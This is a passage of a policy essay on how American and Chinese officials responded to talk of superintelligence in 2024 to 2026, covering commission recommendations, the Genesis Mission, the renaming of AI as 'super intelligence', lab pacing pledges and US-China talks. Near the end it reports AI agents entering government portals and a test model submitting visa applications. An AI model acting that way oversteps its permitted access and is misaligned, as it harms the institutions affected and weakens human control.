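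Barchart, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund then gained about 270 per cent in the first five months of 2026 and came to manage more than $20 billion. Its regulatory filings had shown $13.68 billion, but such filings cover shares and options traded in the United States and omit private holdings such as its large stake in Anthropic. In July the fund lost 67 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that it was still up 80 per cent on the year, so just before the fall an investor's stake must have been worth about five and a half times its January value. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission sent major banks subpoenas about the fund, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026).

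The fund's results are weak evidence of whether AGI is near. It began by betting mainly on listed companies, and a company that sells chips or electricity profits when others spend heavily on AI, regardless of what that spending achieves.

Aschenbrenner's influence on officials is harder to trace. Ivanka Trump publicly praised his essays while her father was running for president, and Fortune reports that Aschenbrenner held private discussions with policymakers. But no official seems to have cited the essays as a reason for a decision.

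### The Commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations that year, MeriTalk reports, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to acquiring AGI, with a role for the Pentagon. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

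The commissioners were worried about China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their view that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that the United States therefore had to get there first. He said that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

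Kuiken reasoned that AGI was worth pursuing because others were pursuing it. That would be strong evidence of feasibility if they had each reached that view independently. But OpenAI's founders had started their company largely because Google was ahead, and competitors who follow one another may know no more than the first of them did. In 1941 Vannevar Bush had asked his own scientists to check the British calculations before anyone spent much money, whereas the Commission asked for funding without giving an estimate of the chance of success.

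Congress does not seem to have set up the programme. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true or were on course, but that most of what he wanted from politicians had not happened. Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, the laboratories had not merged, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry to create a project. The government had also loosened technology export controls, which he wanted tightened. The post treats this verdict as provisional because some of his deadlines run to 2027 or later.

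A government can be fairly sure that a technology is feasible and still have no reason to build it, so the lack of a federal AGI programme doesn't show that Congress thought AGI impossible. The funding model assumes that the technology won't be built unless the recipient pays for it, which was true of the atomic bomb but isn't true of AI. Suppose that AGI would be worth 1,000 to the United States, and that American companies have a 0.60 chance of building it without help. If a federal programme costing 50 would raise that chance to 0.64, it would add only 40, which is less than it costs. If there were no companies and the programme alone had a 0.30 chance of success, it would add 300.

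### What the Genesis Mission is for

A year after the Commission's report, President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration also compared the mission's scale with that of the Apollo programme.

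Trump's order is for scientific computing. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and laboratories and the government's scientific datasets into one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The order's priorities are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. It does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

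The timetable also suggests a modest start. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order contains no budget and makes this depend on money that Congress had already provided or might provide later.

The order's named priorities do not include AI research, although agents that automate research resemble I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines, and better semiconductors would help anyone who wanted to build AGI. A foreign official who saw only the comparison with the Manhattan Project might have concluded that the United States had begun a state race to AGI. One who read the whole order would have learned that the US government expected existing kinds of AI to speed up physics and chemistry, which was not a new idea by 2025.

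### From artificial to "super"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to make the change. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, also commits the executive branch not to acknowledge the old term where it can avoid it.

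Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that American law already gives artificial intelligence, rather than using it in Bostrom's sense. By that definition the technology already exists, because the new term covers everything the old one did. The White House used the term that same week for America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services and will later be able to renew a passport. In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it took over the work of an Artificial Intelligence Task Force from January. It coordinates prosecutions and other enforcement and has no role in building AI.

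Hindustan Times attributes the new name to AI's poor reputation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The White House instead presented the name as a better description of what today's systems can do, in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Trump may well have believed this, but it is a judgement about existing products, not about machines that surpass people at everything.

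A foreign analyst could learn little about feasibility from the change. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that American officials have good evidence of approaching superintelligence at 0.3. If they do, Trump might rename the technology with a probability of 0.5. If they don't, he still has the polls as a reason, so the probability might be 0.4. After the order, the analyst should raise the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.35. (The figures are invented.)

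The order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. A definition that separated superintelligence from ordinary AI would give the analyst more evidence, because the drafters would have to decide whether they were describing something that exists.

### The labs ask for a slower pace

Ten days before Trump's UN speech, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The essay was a feasibility signal as well as a warning, because Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to help improve their successors, a process Good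 had only imagined in 1965.

Trump rejected the central request. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he asked American companies not to slow down, so that the US would stay ahead of China, and that he has consistently dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. An official who believes a warning's claims about capability but not its claims about danger has good reason to go faster.

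He did accept part of the rest. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes it as a task force that coordinates federal policy and does no AI research. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", which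 is much the same reasoning Altman gave in 2015.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on risks from attacks on computers and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". It is also building a system for companies to report breaches and other failures. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

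### How Beijing has responded

China's leaders could have taken American talk of superintelligence as evidence that it can be built, as a sign of rivalry, or as hype. Their public statements suggest they saw it as a sign of rivalry, but aren't conclusive.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the two sides were due to meet by November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry avoided confirming this. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, a ministry spokesperson said that China "respects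 the US side's wording" but kept calling the subject artificial intelligence. The spokesperson also said that the technology was still developing and that all parties could seek consensus "in light of the latest situation". The ministry may have thought the term was silly, or the Chinese government may not have made up its mind yet.

Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and he repeated this when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. This shows that he takes loss of control seriously enough to mention it to another president, but it doesn't commit him to a view on superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes a July speech in which he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal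 access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to give poorer states an alternative to Western systems. Here he treats American leadership as a problem of power and markets, a view that a government could hold whether it expected superintelligence soon or not at all.

Public speeches are poor evidence of private beliefs. In 1942 a foreigner who read only Soviet newspapers would have learned nothing about what Stalin or Beria thought of uranium. Chinese budgets, procurement and internal assessments would be better evidence of whether the Chinese government thinks superintelligence is feasible.

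### Products and chips, or warnings?

Much of this policy would make sense even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence. Trump cited trillions of dollars of investment and a race with adversaries when he moved against state AI laws in December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His June 2026 order on advanced AI and security, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), again refused to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. A few days before the summit at which the two presidents announced the dialogue, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

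US chip policy looks more like bargaining than preparation for a decisive technology. The United States had loosened its export controls by May 2026, then tightened those on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. A government convinced that superintelligence was a few years away and would let the first country to have it dominate the others would be unlikely to have loosened the controls at all. But officials disagree, and those who believe in superintelligence may have lost the argument.

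Commercial rivalry does less to explain why the companies accepted outside auditors, or why two competing powers agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. Those measures look more like a response to warnings. But by September officials also had real incidents to worry about, which may have moved them more than any warning did. Agents from OpenAI had entered an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and Veja reports that such episodes brought unsupervised agents to the attention of both countries. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

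The warnings probably still affected how officials understood these incidents. An official who had never heard of the control problem might have treated them as ordinary hacking and asked the companies for better passwords. The Force instead asked its scientific advisers to study "model control", a modest version of the question that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had put to the founders of AI companies. Amodei and Altman had also just asked for outside oversight, so Trump knew they would offer little resistance if he signed an accord.

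Neither the controls nor the talks had gone far by late November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" and that, according to Trump, they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Almost two months after the agreement on the incident channel, negotiators had still not settled its details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips as still among the main disputes. At the same gathering, Trump said that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not allow any global regulation of it.
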